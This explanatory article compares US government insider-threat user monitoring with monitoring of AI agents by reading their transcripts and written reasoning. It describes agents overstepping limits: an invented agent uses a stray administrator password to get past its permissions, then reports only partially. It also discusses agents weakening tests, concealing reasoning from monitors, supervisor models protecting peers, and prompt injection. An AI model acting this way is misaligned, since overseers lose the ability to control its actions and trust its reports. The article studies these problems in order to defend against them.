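# Monitoring AI agents' transcripts and reasoning on the model of government insider-threat programs

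## How government monitors its users and what an AI agent leaves on record

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access will use it to do harm, deliberately or through carelessness. Since 2011, every United States agency that handles classified information has had to run a program against that risk. A large part of each program is user activity monitoring (UAM), which means recording and reviewing what an identified person does on government devices and networks. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now do something similar with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Once an agent has run, the company reviews its actions and the reasoning it wrote down. Some developers now describe these agents as potential insiders. How far the government's experience applies to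 agents depends a good deal on what each kind of monitoring can record, and the two differ in this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Origins of the government program

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst stationed in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified networks and passed them to WikiLeaks. Manning had a clearance and a working login, so did not need to break in. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011.

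The order, reproduced in the interagency National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, mentions no particular leak and does not retreat from wide access. Its premise is that security requires classified information "to be shared immediately with authorized users around the world", and it calls for "sophisticated and vigilant means" of sharing it securely. One reading is that the government meant to keep the networks open and watch the people on them more closely.

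Most of the order sets up committees, but sections 2 and 6 matter for monitoring. Section 2 requires the head of each agency to appoint a senior official and run an insider threat program. Section 6 creates the Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence and gives it a year to write minimum standards binding on the whole executive branch. Obama issued the National Insider Threat Policy and the Minimum Standards on 21 November 2012, about six weeks after the deadline. The order also bars the bodies it creates from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

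The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) counts twenty-six standards, which cover staffing, training and access to records, among other areas. The Task Force has drawn on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies to explain how to meet them. The policy defines an insider as "any person" with authorised access to a government resource, which leaves the standing of AI agents unclear. However, SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that civilian guidance has begun to include "machine identities".

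Only four of the standards deal with monitoring networks. An agency must be able to monitor user activity on all its classified networks, and it must protect the results and restrict who sees them. Every cleared employee must sign an agreement acknowledging that they are monitored and that the results could be used as evidence against them. A banner on the network must repeat the warning.

### What the software records

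Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), rather than the Minimum Standards, specifies what an agency should capture. CNSS, an interagency body that sets security rules for classified and certain military systems, issued the directive in February 2014. The latest version dates from September 2016 and is not public, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Technical* page, but the Task Force summarised the requirements in a short bulletin, *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017).

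The bulletin lists five minimum capabilities. An agency must be able to record what a person types, capture their screen, and capture the full content of the applications they use, including email, chat and data going in or out. It must also be able to track a document after its name or location has changed, which the bulletin calls "file shadowing". Fifth, everything the software collects must be attributable to a specific user. The Task Force's 2024 guide gives the same list, except that its fifth item is the ability to set triggers. The difference probably matters little in practice, since an investigator needs both alerts to find relevant activity and a way to identify the user responsible.

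User activity monitoring (UAM) goes well beyond the audit logs that any large organisation keeps. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) reproduces the government's list of events that such logs should record, which includes logons, file creation and deletion, writes to external drives, printing, privilege changes and the disabling of the audit mechanism itself. An audit log would show that an employee printed a forty-page file at 7:10 in the evening, while UAM can also show what was on the pages and what the employee typed to a colleague a minute before.

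Directive 504 asks for the capability to observe a person "at any time", which the government can have without recording every screen all day. One vendor's brochure, DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024), describes a product that collects metadata continuously (sessions, processes, files, windows) and captures keystrokes and screens once a user "has been elevated for focused observation", either because of a rule or because someone has marked that user as a person of interest. The brochure is marketing material for a single product and doesn't show how many agencies work this way, but it does show that a supplier can offer selective recording as a way to meet the directive.

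Coverage is also incomplete. According to the Task Force's 2024 guide, UAM can be difficult to deploy on some network segments, especially those of special access programs (the most tightly held classified projects) and sensitive mission systems, where agencies rely on additional auditing instead. Many agencies subscribe to classified networks run by other agencies. A subscriber probably cannot see its own employees' activity in detail unless a written agreement with the provider gives it that access.

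Keystroke capture cannot record handwriting. In May 2025 the authorities arrested Nathan Vilas Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. He had allegedly tried to pass handwritten notes, derived from Top Secret material, to someone he thought was a foreign agent. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), an opinion article, uses the case to argue for modernising Directive 504, but a modernised directive would not remove this limit. A monitor on the device may record that a person opened a document and how long it stayed on the screen, but not the notes the person took by hand.

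### From trigger to referral

No team of analysts could read all this material, so software filters it first. The Task Force's 2024 guide defines a trigger as "a set of logical statements" that software applies to a stream of data to produce an alert when something anomalous occurs. A hypothetical trigger might raise an alert if a user copies more than 200 files to an external drive between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. and has done nothing like it in the past ninety days.

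Each condition in such a rule is a guess about how a spy or leaker behaves differently from an ordinary employee. According to the guide, the more advanced programs review their triggers statistically and drop those that collect data needlessly, and agency lawyers check that each trigger is legal. Employees know they are monitored, but the rules that set off an alert are kept secret. The guide recommends that agencies classify the monitoring plan, let only a few people know all its details, and keep the logic even from the staff who install the software, because system administrators have the widest access and most need watching.

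Suppose that a logistics officer sets off the invented trigger one night. The alert goes to an analyst with the recorded activity in readable form, ideally in near real time. Some programs can replay the screen almost like a video. The Task Force treats UAM more as work that analysts do than as a product that an agency installs, because the activity still has to be interpreted. Two hundred files on a drive could be theft or preparation for a move to another office, and the recording may not show which.

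The alert goes to a central team, which most agencies call the hub. The hub compares the alert with whatever else the agency holds on the person. The National Insider Threat Task Force's Minimum Standards entitle it to security files, polygraph reports, records of entry to buildings, travel and foreign-contact reports, financial disclosures, payroll and disciplinary files. The 2017 guide, now superseded, gave a more detailed list of useful personnel records: complaints about lateness, garnished wages, substance-abuse and mental-health records, and equal-opportunity complaints. Agencies can also check outside sources for border crossings, bankruptcies and credit reports, within the limits of privacy law.

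These records can clear a person as well as incriminate them. The matter may end if the personnel file shows that the logistics officer starts a new post on Monday, but not if it shows an unreported trip abroad and a sudden debt. *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024) requires each Department of Defense component to maintain such a hub for the "fusion of disparate data sources". The general standard is looser, and an agency can meet it with a working group whose members bring their paper files to a meeting.

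The hub first triages the alert, checking whether the activity took place and under what circumstances. If the concern is serious enough, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry, using its own staff or trained investigators elsewhere in the agency. Written procedures must ensure that the inquiry respects the person's rights and does not spoil evidence for a later prosecution. Lesser matters go to the security office, human resources, the inspector general or an employee assistance program. Where classified information may have reached a foreign power, the agency must refer the case to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1995. The hub documents each matter, and most programs follow a referral to its outcome, partly to improve their own process.

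The standards also require inquiries to protect whistleblowers. This is hard because network activity can look exactly the same whether an employee is gathering documents for a lawful complaint to an inspector general or for a newspaper.

### What the maturity framework adds

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (November 2018) lists nineteen further elements for agencies that want to go beyond the minimum standards. Agencies choose which elements to adopt, and the Task Force does not formally grade them on the result.

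The largest extension is in coverage. The Minimum Standards require monitoring on classified networks, whereas the framework would require it on every government device and network that cleared staff can reach, including unclassified ones. The argument is that behaviour on an ordinary office network helps to explain an anomaly on a secret one. Coverage has not expanded steadily. A Department of Defense memorandum of August 2023 has the term "stand-down" in its title, referring to user activity monitoring on the department's unclassified network. The department incorporated and cancelled that memorandum, along with other documents, in its instruction of December 2024.

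Under another element, agencies monitor and independently audit their own insider-threat staff. The Laatsch case is an obvious argument for this, because Nextgov reported that he knew how to exploit the systems meant to detect him.

The remaining monitoring and analysis elements mostly change how a program interprets its data. A trigger alone responds to a single event. The framework encourages agencies to establish a baseline of normal behaviour and to give people risk scores that combine behavioural and workplace factors, so that several small oddities can add up. Case-management software helps staff connect such signs over longer periods. The National Insider Threat Task Force observes that warning signs often lead to inquiries that staff resolve quickly without any response, but that these closed inquiries may still form a pattern if someone has recorded them. Behavioural scientists suggest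 innocent explanations and look for biases in the analysts' judgments. Finally, regular exercises run invented scenarios through the system to test whether the triggers and thresholds work.

The minimum technical requirements in CNSS Directive 504 may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out new governance for the CNSS, and SecurityWeek reports that the memorandum gave the committee three months to revise certain directives and review all its existing policies.

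### An agent's run and its transcript

For AI agents, the nearest thing to this body of rules is much thinner. The research organisation RAND has a page of guidance on the subject, *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, which treats such recording as a practice that helps to detect misuse and near misses. It borrows its definition of agent monitoring from a software vendor and points readers to commercial products. One of these is Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management, which sits in the list next to general software-monitoring services such as Datadog. There is no counterpart in it to the five capabilities of Directive 504. (The words can confuse here. In the government's UAM glossary an "agent" is the monitoring program that runs on an employee's computer.)

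As an example of what a record contains, suppose an engineer at a medical supplier tells an agent to find out why the nightly invoice export fails and fix it. The agent has a command line and a login that lets it read the billing database but not change it.

The agent first reasons in writing that a malformed date in one record seems to be breaking the export, and that correcting it requires write access, which its login lacks. It notes that a settings file in the same folder contains the administrator's password, and that using this password would be quicker than asking. The agent then makes a tool call, a command that opens the database with the administrator's password and changes the date. The database returns a result showing that one row was updated. The agent runs the export again, gets a success message, and tells the engineer in its final report that a malformed date had broken the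 export and that the export now works.

An AI agent's transcript is the full record of a task, from the instruction to the agent's report, including every message, tool call and result in between. Its chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts or answers.

Everything in the agent's final report is true, and an engineer who read only the report would find nothing wrong. But the tool call shows the agent using a credential that nobody had given it. The missing permission also came up in the chain of thought before the agent went around it, which rules out at least one innocent explanation, that the agent mistook the administrator's login for its own.

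A government hub has no equivalent of that passage of reasoning. Its analysts infer what a person intended from circumstances such as debts, trips and the time of night. An agent has no debts and takes no trips, so most of the records a hub would compare with an alert do not exist. A developer can instead look up other runs of the same model. Attribution to a "specific user", in the words of Directive 504, is also less straightforward for an agent. A transcript can identify the run, the model version and the person who gave the instruction, but a thousand runs of the same model may be going at once, and it is not obvious which of the three counts as the user.

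An agent's transcript can be more complete than the record of a human user's activity. An agent acts through messages and tool calls, and the software that carries them can log them all. As long as the logging works and the agent stays within that software, it can't act without leaving a record, as a person can by writing a note by hand.

The transcript does not record the computation that produced its words. A language model produces text in fragments of about a word, and before each fragment appears, it performs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on internal values called activations. The chain of thought is text produced in the same way as the final report, and it may or may not correspond to what determined the next action. In the invented run, the command with the administrator's password could have appeared with no sentence about it beforehand. It could also have followed a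 sentence giving a reason other than the real one, and a reader of the transcript would have had no direct way to tell. A developer with access to the model's internals can save the activations, but they are long lists of numbers, and working out what they represent is a research field of its own.

The transcript can also omit some of what a tool did, because it records only what the tool returned. If an agent starts a program that runs for hours, the transcript may show only the starting command and one line of output. Finding out the rest requires logs from the machine itself, the kind agencies already keep for human users.

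### How a monitor reads a run

Like the government, a company whose agents complete many thousands of runs a day has more material than its staff can read, so it usually has another language model read it first. A system that reads transcripts or chains of thought and flags suspected misconduct is called a monitor.

The monitor receives instructions describing the kinds of misconduct to look for, such as using credentials that nobody supplied, disabling a test, or sending data outside the company. It then receives as much of the transcript as the developer chooses to show it and returns a score, often with a few sentences of explanation. The developer sets a threshold, and a run that scores above it is sent to a person or stopped. Some monitors read a run after it has ended. Others read each step before the software carries it out, which can prevent the harm but slows the agent down.

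A monitor with the full transcript of the invoice run might score it 85 out of 100 and cite the password. If the same monitor had only the final report, it would have no grounds for more than a very low score. If it had the tool calls but not the chain of thought, it would find the administrator's login but might not be able to tell whether the engineer had approved its use in an earlier conversation.

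By itself, a score of 85 only ranks this run above others that the same monitor scored lower. It can be read as an 85 per cent chance of misconduct only if somebody has tested the monitor on runs where the truth is known and found misconduct in about 85 per cent of those that scored 85.

A trigger could also have caught this run if someone had written a rule about administrator passwords. Such rules need few resources and give consistent results, but they catch only what their author foresaw. A language model can recognise misconduct that fits a general description even if no rule mentions it, but its judgements are harder to predict and audit. The two methods are easy to combine. The closest government equivalent to a monitor's score is the maturity framework's risk score, which also combines many weak signs into one number, with people setting the threshold.

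### How to measure either system

Four terms describe how well monitoring works, and they apply equally to a trigger on a classified network and a monitor reading transcripts.

- The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of actual misconduct that the system flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the system flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real misconduct.
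- The **base rate** is how common misconduct is among everything under monitoring.

People often confuse the detection rate with precision, though the two can differ widely. The detection rate is the share of wrongdoers the system catches, while precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. A system that flags everybody has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The false-positive rate is also easy to misread, because it is the share of innocent cases that get flagged, not the share of alerts that are wrong. When misconduct is rare, most alerts can be false even if the false-positive rate is very low.

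Precision and the detection rate are also estimated differently. To estimate precision, an agency or a developer investigates each alert fully and counts how many were correct. Estimating the detection rate requires knowing about the misconduct that nobody flagged, and an agency does not know which spies it missed. A developer can build test runs that contain known misconduct and count how many the monitor flags, though planted misconduct may not resemble the kind that arises on its own.

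The table puts the two systems next to each other as they stand, with monitoring of agents in its usual form.

| | Government user activity monitoring | Monitoring of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Under watch | Each user of a classified network, by name | Each run of an agent; the link to one identifiable "user" is looser |
| On record | Keystrokes, application content, screens and the movement of files, at least once closer observation begins; the hub adds personnel, security and travel records | The transcript: instructions, messages, chain of thought, tool calls and their results |
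| Hidden | What the person thinks, says aloud or writes on paper; parts of some sensitive networks | Computation that the model does not write down; effects of a command that the tool does not report |
| Reviewers | Analysts in the hub, then investigators, in some cases the FBI | Usually another language model, then a person for runs above the threshold |
| How much they read | Software applies triggers to the data; people read what a trigger or a colleague's report selects | A monitor can read every run from start to finish; people read mainly what it flags |

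## Three views on watching AI agents as insiders

An AI agent's transcript and an employee's activity record differ enough that people draw opposite lessons from the government's experience. Some think companies should watch agents the way agencies watch cleared staff, and can do it better. Others consider surveillance the weakest tool in an insider-threat program and would limit access first. Some research suggests that an agent is too unlike a watched person for the comparison to help much. These are positions more than organised camps, and several of the best arguments for them come from people writing about other subjects, including nuclear security and sign language in chimpanzees.

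### The case for watching agents as insiders

On 18 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published a plan for protecting itself against its own agents. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means training models to act as their developers intend. DeepMind's plan covers what a company should do if alignment fails. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, DeepMind assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and could try to evade oversight. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, describes the plan as a layered security system that treats agents as potential rogue insiders.

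The assumption is a precaution, much as an agency monitors every cleared employee without suspecting most of them. DeepMind says that truly dangerous autonomous agents do not exist yet. Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment team, told Kahn that the team borrows a lot from security because that field already deals with employees who might be malicious. He added that "AI is systematically different from humans." For example, agents can act much faster and on a larger scale than a rogue employee.

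John "Four" Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, pointed to a difference between employees' permissions and agents'. In most organisations a systems administrator has access that a receptionist lacks, because the two have different jobs. An agent may do work that belongs to several jobs, and as more of a workflow is automated, it becomes hard to say which employee the agent is working for. Flynn therefore wants permissions that change with the task, so that an agent might have access to a database for one task and lose it minutes later for another. He also wants a monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and can cut off access when the two differ.

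Other security practitioners apply the same model to agents. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends asking "all of the usual insider things" about an agent, such as whether it is opening unusual resources or attempting operations that make no sense for its role. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, argues that agents do not need a separate program, according to SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). The columnist, who runs a security company that hosted Venables at its conference booth, probably has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, Chris Harris, who runs the public-sector business of the monitoring vendor DTEX, expects agents to become a bigger insider threat as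 companies adopt them, and David Soto of the security company Trellix asks the government to amend its existing rules to spell out what each one means when an agent is acting.

Supporters can point to four advantages over government insider-threat programs: the record is complete, a machine can read all of it, it stays available for new searches, and it includes the agent's written reasoning.

The record is complete only if someone has built the logging. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet, public-sector technology chief at the security company Illumio, cites a bulletin from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets most cleared personnel. According to the bulletin, 44 per cent of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents did. A developer that runs its own agents on its own machines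 is probably much better placed to keep such a record than an agency that buys them.

Federal practitioners already want AI to do more of the work of monitoring people. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) contrasts older methods, which relied on fixed rules and manual review of logs, with AI that can find subtle anomalies in large bodies of data, but it also warns of bias. James Shappell, who directs DCSA's insider-threat analysis centre, told an INSA audience that his agency is using AI to detect problems earlier while keeping a human in the loop, MeriTalk reported. Monitoring with AI faces fewer obstacles when the subject is an agent, because an agent has no private life to intrude on, although its transcripts may contain a good deal about the people it works for.

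Developers can also search old transcripts for misconduct they have only just learned to recognize. Suppose a developer discovers in June that its agents have been passing a software test by quietly weakening it. The developer can add this trick to the monitor's instructions and run the monitor over every transcript since January. A government program that records screens only after a trigger has no earlier recordings to check. DeepMind reviewed about a million past coding tasks in this way and used the findings to build a live monitor. A developer can also return an agent to the moment before a suspicious act and see whether it does the same thing again, which is impossible with a human insider.

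Written reasoning is the most distinctive advantage, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best argument for its value. The argument rests on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, produces text. For each fragment of text, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers of computation. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only by becoming text, which the model reads as input when it produces the next fragment. So a line of thought with more consecutive steps than the layers allow has to pass through the written text at some point. The text serves as working memory, somewhat as paper does for a person doing long division.

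Korbak and colleagues also observe that models, which learn from human writing, by default use this working memory in language that humans can understand, though their design does not require it. If the most harmful acts require long planning, the plan should appear where a monitor can read it. A model would probably need such planning to secretly copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of a company. A human spy, by contrast, can plan for years without writing anything down. Even when a task does not require written reasoning, models often write out what they are doing, and researchers have found phrases as blunt as "Let's sabotage".

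Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that a company using one AI system to supervise another depends on the supervisor to report what it finds. If the supervisor protects its peer instead, she told Axios, "the entire oversight architecture breaks." One answer, included in DeepMind's plan, is to make the supervisor a less sophisticated model that the company has more reason to trust, but that model must then make sense of work by a more capable system.

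### The case for limiting access first

The government's experience looks less encouraging if we start with its failures. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such failures from nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and bodyguards to help the people who protect nuclear material. It does not discuss AI or rank the tools of an insider-threat program, but its cases show several separate ways that watching people can fail.

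Sometimes the signs are plain and nobody acts on them. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that he thought suicide bombing was justified, and an FBI-run task force had intercepted his messages to a foreign terrorist. His formal evaluations were all positive, partly because removing him would have taken a lot of work and he was about to move to another base. Two offices of the task force each believed the other was following his messages. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of sabotage by computer staff, in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or coworker.

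In other cases, false alarms wear people out. At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They had set off multiple detectors, but the guards had apparently grown tired of checking the alarms.

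An insider may also know how the monitoring works. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI's counterintelligence staff, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. Guards are insiders too, and in one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, they were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts. Song worries about a version of this problem with AI supervisors.

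Finally, an insider may have no character flaw to detect. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Belfast to force the managers to help open the vault, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. AI agents can similarly be turned by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and an agent that reads them obeys, so an agent with no history of misconduct can start following an attacker's instructions halfway through a task.

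Bunn and Sagan call screening and monitoring important and warn only against assuming that either will always work. They do not claim that surveillance is the weakest part of the toolkit, and their method could not support a ranking, because a collection of failures leaves out the times monitoring succeeded. Restrictions on access also fail in their cases. The Northern Bank vault already required two people, and researchers in a study they cite defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes each on average.

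The argument for putting access first therefore needs more support, and people who sell and run federal networks have supplied it. They follow a principle called zero trust, under which a network checks each request for access and trusts no user or device merely for being inside it. At a zero-trust event in Arlington, Virginia, on 2 December 2026, Barlet told agencies that with an AI agent "You're potentially deploying the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face." He meant this as a reason to decide what an agent can reach before deploying it. MeriTalk reported that he wants agencies to authorise connections to particular data sources, block all others by default, and enforce these limits in the network rather than rely on the instructions they give the agent.

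Speed is a large part of the reasoning. Nitin Pillai, technology chief at the security company Appgate, said at the same event that analysts who investigate an alert and then step in by hand may be too slow to prevent a theft. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT proposed what he called "zero persistent anything," in which an agent would receive conditional permission for one task and lose it afterwards. All three men work for companies that sell to the government, and Pillai's is developing an automatic kill switch for agents, but that does not affect whether their argument is sound. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* also argues that "visibility alone does not control behavior."

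The invented invoice agent shows why this view is appealing. A monitor that read the finished run would have caught the agent too late. If nobody had left the administrator's password in a settings file, there would have been no misuse to detect. But the example also poses a problem for this view, because the agent's own login was already restricted, and the transcript was needed to show how the agent got around that limit.

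In August 2025 attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, reports that they took data from more than 700 organisations without having to breach the agent itself, because its tokens already gave them all the access they needed. A monitor reading the agent's transcripts and reasoning would probably have found no sign of the theft. Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, says such access accumulates because developers connect an agent to one more tool to solve an immediate problem, and nobody goes back to review the total. In May 2026 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency published guidance on AI agents with allied governments. By his account, its core instruction is to know exactly what an agent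 can reach before granting it access. He thinks few agencies could produce that inventory on demand.

Some officials who run federal systems agree with this order of priorities. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He also doubted that agencies with shrinking resources could keep a person involved at every step, while Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. If Rojas is right about resources, the case is stronger for controls that don't need a person to read transcripts.

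The measures that government researchers recommend alongside surveillance are harder to apply to AI agents. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on decades of defence personnel research, favours human factors and social science over purely technological approaches. Bunn and Sagan likewise urge managers to deal with bullying bosses and listen to complaints, since 92 per cent of the computer saboteurs in the study they cite acted after a dismissal, dispute or similar event at work. A developer's closest equivalent is to train the agent better. An organisation that has only bought the agent can't do that, so it has to rely more on limiting the agent's access.

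Access limits cannot prevent an agent from doing harm within its assigned task. An agent that is allowed to write code can also write bad code. Kahn reports Shah's example of an agent that hides flaws in its results so that its users reach the wrong conclusion. An agent could do this without opening any file outside its permissions.

### The case against the comparison

Shah is also a senior author on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which gives the best argument for reading an agent's reasoning. The paper's subtitle describes this opportunity as "new and fragile", and its explanation of why the opportunity is fragile is the main reason to doubt that an agent's reasoning resembles a person's private notes.

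Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct final answers. In the simplest version, training neither rewards nor punishes the reasoning that comes before the answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, this is why the reasoning can reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. But it also means that whether the reasoning stays revealing depends on how the developer trains the model, and a developer could lose this property unintentionally.

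They describe several ways this could happen. With much more reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning might drift away from readable English, since only the answer is rewarded. A developer might begin to grade the reasoning directly, perhaps to make it shorter or to keep offensive material out, and the text might then reflect the grading more than how the model actually reached its decision. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Or the developer might adopt a new design in which the model does its intermediate thinking in numbers and doesn't need to write it down.

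Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeated the warning about training and model design. As a remedy, it proposes continuing to measure the reasoning's legibility, which is roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and its coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the steps that led to the answer. Both are easy to track, but a reasoning text could score well on both and still leave out a motive.

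The argument from working memory also has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that some of the reasoning on a hard task must pass through the text, but a model might write down the harmless part and keep the incriminating part in its internal computation. Some dangerous acts also require little reasoning, such as using a password left in a settings file. Finally, Korbak and colleagues cannot say to what extent the known examples of models revealing misbehavior in their reasoning come from necessity, rather than from a habit that a later model might lose or override.

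Another difference from human monitoring is that developers may respond to misconduct in an agent's reasoning by changing the training to remove it. Dismissing an employee for copying files may make other employees more careful, but it does not alter how they think. The more developers act on the record of an agent's reasoning, the less they may be able to rely on it. Korbak and colleagues note that even using a monitor only to find and repair loopholes in training could, over many rounds, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

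*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology to examine research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this for an invented phrase. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the ones they hoped to see.

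Summerfield and colleagues think that parts of the scheming research repeat these mistakes. Some widely quoted findings are single anecdotes, and many studies lack a comparison that could rule out a more mundane explanation. In some experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and treat its wavering between them as sinister because one of the goals is to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocuous version in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers in the same way. They similarly criticize Anthropic's experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, because the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal.

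They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly and improvise in the part. The audience can't infer the actor's own desires, or what he will do after the performance, from his willingness to break a rival's legs on stage. A language model can likewise take on many roles, depending on its instructions. When a government hub investigates an employee, it assumes that one person with lasting motives connects the debt, the unreported trip and the copied files. It is not clear what would similarly connect a thousand runs of one model.

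Summerfield and colleagues do not discuss insider-threat programs, but their criticism applies fairly directly to a monitor's report. If a monitor writes that an agent "tried to conceal its intentions", a human reviewer may mistake an interpretation for an observation. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a chain of thought that appears to show scheming is suggestive, but they warn against reading it literally. They cite experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the answer to a question. The model often changed its answer to match the hint, but mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. (A later passage in the paper reverses the figure, apparently by mistake.) Some people interpret the omission as deceit. Summerfield and colleagues ask how often a model with nothing to hide would also omit the hint, and nobody seems to have established that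 baseline.

They say explicitly that they are not dismissing the risk. Their examples also date from mid-2025 or earlier, before agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. A break-in does damage whatever the agent's inner state, but what the developer should do next depends on that state. Better wording may solve the problem if the agent was following a badly worded instruction, but not if it pursues harmful goals that nobody gave it. In that case, the developer also has reason to distrust the agent's other work.

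### Where the views agree

Nobody quoted here thinks monitoring alone is enough. Shah told Axios that aligning the system always comes first but that "it's always good to have multiple layers of defense." Bunn and Sagan advise security managers never to put too much faith in any one element of a system, and Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought only in addition to other safety research.

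Advocates of monitoring and advocates of restricting access each support both measures. Flynn's proposal covers permissions as much as observation. In FedScoop, Barlet advises agencies to check authorisation, watch for unusual behaviour, and plan for the suspicious acts that monitoring will miss. His colleagues' demand that each agent have its own identity would also help monitoring, because a log entry under an employee's name does not show whether the employee or the agent acted. CISA seems to be moving towards both measures. Its revised Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September 2026, adds guidance on AI, and Barlet reads the revision as giving more attention to access control.

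There is also broad agreement that harm does not require malice. DeepMind says that most of what its monitors have flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish. Bunn and Sagan criticise the International Atomic Energy Agency for defining insiders by their malice, and quote a security expert who thinks careless employees are a greater threat than malicious ones. Calling an agent an "insider" therefore implies less about its motives than it seems to. This somewhat weakens the objection about motives, because a company can stop an agent from deleting a database without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

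### Five questions that divide them

The three views still differ on where to spend effort first and how much to rely on an alert. Both issues depend on five factual questions, and the views lead to different expectations about most of them.

The three views differ on how much misconduct monitoring is likely to detect. The case for watching agents as insiders depends on a high detection rate and on the chain of thought revealing something that the tool calls do not. People who would put access controls first expect that a skilled or manipulated insider will often get through. If comparing agents to people is misleading, detection rates may be high on today's models and then fall as training changes, so a single good result would settle little. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a fair test would include a team trying to defeat the monitor.

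Monitoring can fail if too many alerts are false or nobody has time to read them. The guards at Y-12 had more alarms than they were willing to check. Supporters of monitoring can reply that false alarms do less harm with agents, because a developer can discard a suspicious step and have the model produce another without accusing anyone. That works before the agent has carried out the step, but it helps less when somebody must investigate a finished run or when a false alarm has just shut down an important system. Pillai accepts that agencies may want to keep a person in charge of such shutdowns for this reason.

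Organizations may also fail to act on a correct alert. Hasan's superiors had ample warning, and better detection alone would not have made them act. With AI agents, software can respond within seconds, and a developer can withdraw a model entirely, but whether companies do so depends on their staff and incentives, much as it did in the army. The choice of response also affects later monitoring if retraining a model after one discovery makes further misconduct harder to recognize.

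People and models may behave differently when they know they are being watched. A government program can do some good simply by deterring employees. A model might also behave better when it recognises that it is being observed, but its good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models that know about the monitor can deliberately disguise their reasoning. If they can, the working-memory argument holds only when the disguise itself is too hard to manage.

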